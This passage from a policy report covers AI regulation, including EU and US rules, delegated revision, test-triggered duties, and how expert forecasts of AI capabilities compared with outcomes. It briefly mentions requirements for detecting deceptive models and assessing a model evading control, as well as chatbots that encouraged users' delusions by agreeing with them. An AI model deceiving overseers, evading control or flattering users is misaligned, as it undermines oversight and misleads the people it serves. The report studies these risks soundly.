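In the five months between the two decisions, the EU published its code and began to apply the duties behind it. Google had agreed to sign the code, which may have influenced its decision, although it attributed the change to its research. OpenAI signed too, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation for the models it offers in Europe, even though it had removed that duty from its own framework.

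Competition can also lead companies to weaken their rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI discloses the reduction publicly and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. SB 53 limits such changes a little by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. Developers can still make the change, and the law concerns only catastrophic risks, so a company can stop covering persuasion in its framework without breaking the law.

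| Rules | Persuasion | Weapons and hacking | Who can change what they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | If manipulative or deceptive and significantly harmful | Not listed | EU legislators |
| EU code of practice | Companies must assess it | Companies must assess both | The AI Office, with companies and experts |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not listed, but some automated fraud may count | Both, if the harm is large enough | State legislators |
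| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Dropped | Tracks both | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework since September 2025 | Added | Tracks both | Google DeepMind |

### Letting officials change the rules

Legislators can speed up revision by delegating it, as the EU did with the compute threshold. A delegated act might take between six months and a year, including three to six months for objections and a few more for drafting. That is not much faster than the eight months the EU needed for its amending law, but the EU was facing a deadline then, and most laws take far longer.

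Delegation reduces scrutiny because elected representatives debate the power once, and officials then decide how to use it. This may be acceptable for a numerical threshold such as 10²⁵ or a list of dangerous viruses. It is riskier for persuasion, because officials who could decide at short notice which arguments a chatbot may make would have power over political speech, including criticism of the government. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting officials add tests and reporting duties, which don't restrict the arguments themselves, while keeping the power to ban for itself.

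### Reviewing the rules on a schedule

A fixed review date ensures that someone looks at the rules even without a scandal. If reviews happen every two years and a new ability is equally likely to appear at any time, the next review will come a year later on average, and two years later at worst. At AISI's rate for hacking, an ability would grow almost sixfold during the average delay. Yearly reviews would halve the delay.

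More frequent reviews leave companies less certain about what they will have to do. A developer that spends a year building safeguards may find that the rules have changed by the time it finishes. The EU code's drafters wanted a regular schedule partly so that companies could at least plan for the date. They also proposed emergency updates, which they wanted to be rare because these would take effect immediately.

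A review also changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. California's yearly reports will contain only recommendations, which a busy or divided legislature can ignore.

### Letting test results trigger duties

A rule can also impose duties automatically when a model reaches a certain score, so the response begins on the day of the test. The EU's code partly works this way, since a company must apply the safeguards it planned for a tier once its model reaches that tier.

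How well such a rule works depends on its test. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model that raised support for a policy by more than 15 percentage points. In the American experiments, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points when it was simply told to persuade and 11.0 when it was told to use facts, so only the first instruction would have brought it under the law. A company could choose the instruction that gave the lower result, or not know about the other. The code's safety margin is meant to allow for such errors, but in this case it would have had to be more than four points.

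Tests of whether a model could help someone make weapons have the same weakness, as Anthropic's uncertain judgements about biology show. Legal duties triggered by a written virology test would take effect quickly and perhaps too often, while duties triggered by a laboratory trial would take effect months after the model's release. A law could use both, requiring cheap precautions after the written test and expensive ones after the trial.

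Testing requirements also depend on having someone to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says one proposed requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, the government would have to allow the release of untested models or make companies wait. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

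Supporters of private testing think it will adapt faster. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom says he prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers, accountable for results, to writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place". Competition might produce better tests, but it could also reward verifiers who are easy to satisfy. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

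## Forecasts compared with what happened

A legislature that writes a rule before an ability exists has to guess which ability will come next and roughly when. Researchers can now check some earlier predictions about AI. Experts mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory trial.

### Matching expert virologists

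The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). The institute asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and most expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government relying on the typical forecast would have planned for a date at least five years too late.

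The institute also asked experts how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched the top virologists. AI's virology skills may not explain the whole increase, because an expert might reason that if AI matches virologists this early, it must be advancing quickly in other dangerous ways too.

Experts' estimates imply that rules could remove about nine tenths of the added danger. Their median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

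### Predicting the laboratory trial

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 people expected before they saw the results. The table shows their median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

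| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters expected it to double. The groups of forecasters were small enough that the differences between them could be due to chance. Chance in the trial does not easily explain why even the superforecasters' 16% was too high, because four successes among 77 novices are consistent with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%.

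Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if newer models have stopped making the planning mistakes that held many participants back.

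The initial 0.3% is odd, because o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so the answers are not necessarily contradictory. Still, the mismatch suggests that governments should be careful about basing rules on experts' predictions of what they would think if a model passed a certain test.

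### Panels on general progress

Forecasters have also underestimated AI outside biology. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that level in July 2025.

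One surprise proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. All four surprises were in the same direction, but they had a common cause, the rapid general improvement of language models. They are therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than four unrelated mistakes would be.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. In September 2026, a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in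 November.

Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules rather than doubts about AI's ability. Panellists pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet if the question required an award. A forecaster could therefore have foreseen the breakthrough and still answered 5%.

Before LEAP's survey closed, a model had nearly reached the time horizon on software tasks that its experts forecast for the end of 2026. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest horizon, at 80% reliability, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8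 May.

A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was the average pace between 2019 and 2025. At the faster pace AISI calculated for the period since late 2024, the horizon would have reached about six hours. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but still not clearly better than the formula. Officials could therefore reasonably extend a trend themselves, although they would have to choose which years to base it on.

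### Altman on persuasion

In October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. He gave no date or probability and defined neither ability. AI now beats champion debaters in typed conversations about British policy, which is superhuman persuasion in a narrow sense. But its lead disappeared when it had to write at a human pace, and nobody has compared it with persuaders whom listeners already know and trust.

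General intelligence is no easier to define. LEAP asked about AI that could outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly every task in every non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. In spring 2026 the median expert expected it around 2050, if it came this century. By that standard, persuasion came before general intelligence. But the experts answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs and may have changed their minds since. Altman will have been right about the order if AI's general ability surpasses people's in ten years, though his "well before" would seem an overstatement if that happened next year.

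Altman also thought superhuman persuasion might have strange consequences. Tadepalli finds no sign of them in elections or on social media. The conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged delusions were strange, but the chatbots were agreeing with people rather than out-arguing them. In an October 2026 post that Tadepalli quotes, Elon Musk still described "super persuasive super intelligences" as a future development, with both abilities in the same system.

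### Narayanan and Kapoor on people's own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, particularly if the trained people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. No experiment described so far meets all the conditions in this prediction.

| Experiment | Trained human persuaders | Measured an action | Against the person's interest |
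|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with money for right answers | No | Yes | Yes, slightly |
| Conversations about British policy | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Donations from a £1 bonus | Yes | Yes | Only if interest means money |
| Petition signatures | None | Yes | Not clearly |

In the donation experiment, AI outdid professional canvassers. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what counts as someone's interest. If only money counts, donors acted against their interests, and AI has already beaten trained people at persuading them to do so, at least when each worked alone by typing. But many people want to help children and are glad to have given a few pence. For them, donating may serve their interests, and the canvasser or the AI may only have reminded them of something they cared about.

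A fairer test would repeat the quiz with professional salespeople instead of amateurs. Participants would lose money for each wrong answer, without benefiting a good cause, and the salespeople could work in teams and use prepared arguments. If AI still misled far more participants than the salespeople did, the prediction would be wrong for small stakes. Researchers could not ethically run the test with people's life savings.

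Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting geopolitical events, and the results so far come closer to settling it. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Professional forecasters still beat AI systems in a 2026 tournament described in *FutureEval Spring Results*.

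Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the best systems on ForecastBench may partly be repeating prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Even if the systems now match people, they don't meaningfully outperform them, so this prediction stands for now. ForecastBench also covers much more than geopolitics.

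### Barnett on American rules

In 2023 Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Such requirements could include testing a model in a simulation or having a second model check its answers for lies. The forecast has eight years left to run, and no federal rule of this kind exists yet. The California and New York laws make developers publish how they assess the risk of a model evading control, but they do not prescribe tests for deception.

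Barnett expected American policy to tighten steadily, but it has not. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI safety in 2025, as the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* recounts. That December, he signed an order against state AI laws, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

In June 2026 the administration partly changed course. A new order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The export limits on two Claude models followed within days. In September the White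 House announced another order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The reversal of 2025 fits Barnett's expectation less well than Harrison Durland's worry that governments would delay or dilute their plans. The events of 2026 are more favourable to Barnett, because officials and legislators responded to a visible advance in hacking. Three years without a rule is only mild evidence against Barnett's forecast. If the chance of a rule had been the same every year and added up to 75% by 2035, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of one by now, and there would still be a 63% chance of one in the remaining time. Barnett expected rules to come as AI became more powerful, which would put more of the chance in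 later years.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of such rules at 82% in early 2026. The figure appears beside Manifold's question *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which was about banning the release of dangerous models and resolved as "no".

### How far to trust the scores

A forecast's score can depend on a technicality. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks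 from AI*. For anyone interested in how fast governments can act, it was probably still the kind of event the question was about.

Survey reports can also misstate what people predicted. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a question that asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The report treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects everyone to agree in 2030 on what happened, could answer that the most likely share is zero. The report would then treat that answer as a zero chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute later revised the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

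People tend to remember the forecasts that were furthest off, such as those about virology and the Mathematical Olympiad. The same 2022 tournament also produced large errors in the other direction. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Many other questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and such results seldom make news. The predictions by Altman, Barnett, and Narayanan and Kapoor are not a fair sample either, because they attracted attention for who made them or how bold they were.

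Most of the scored results come from one institute, and none of those described here measures how well experts predicted AI's persuasive effect. The questions that matter most for rule-making also take the longest to answer. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were more accurate about the near future did not differ consistently from the others in their views on catastrophic risks this century. Governments therefore cannot yet use track records to decide whose warnings about such risks to trust.
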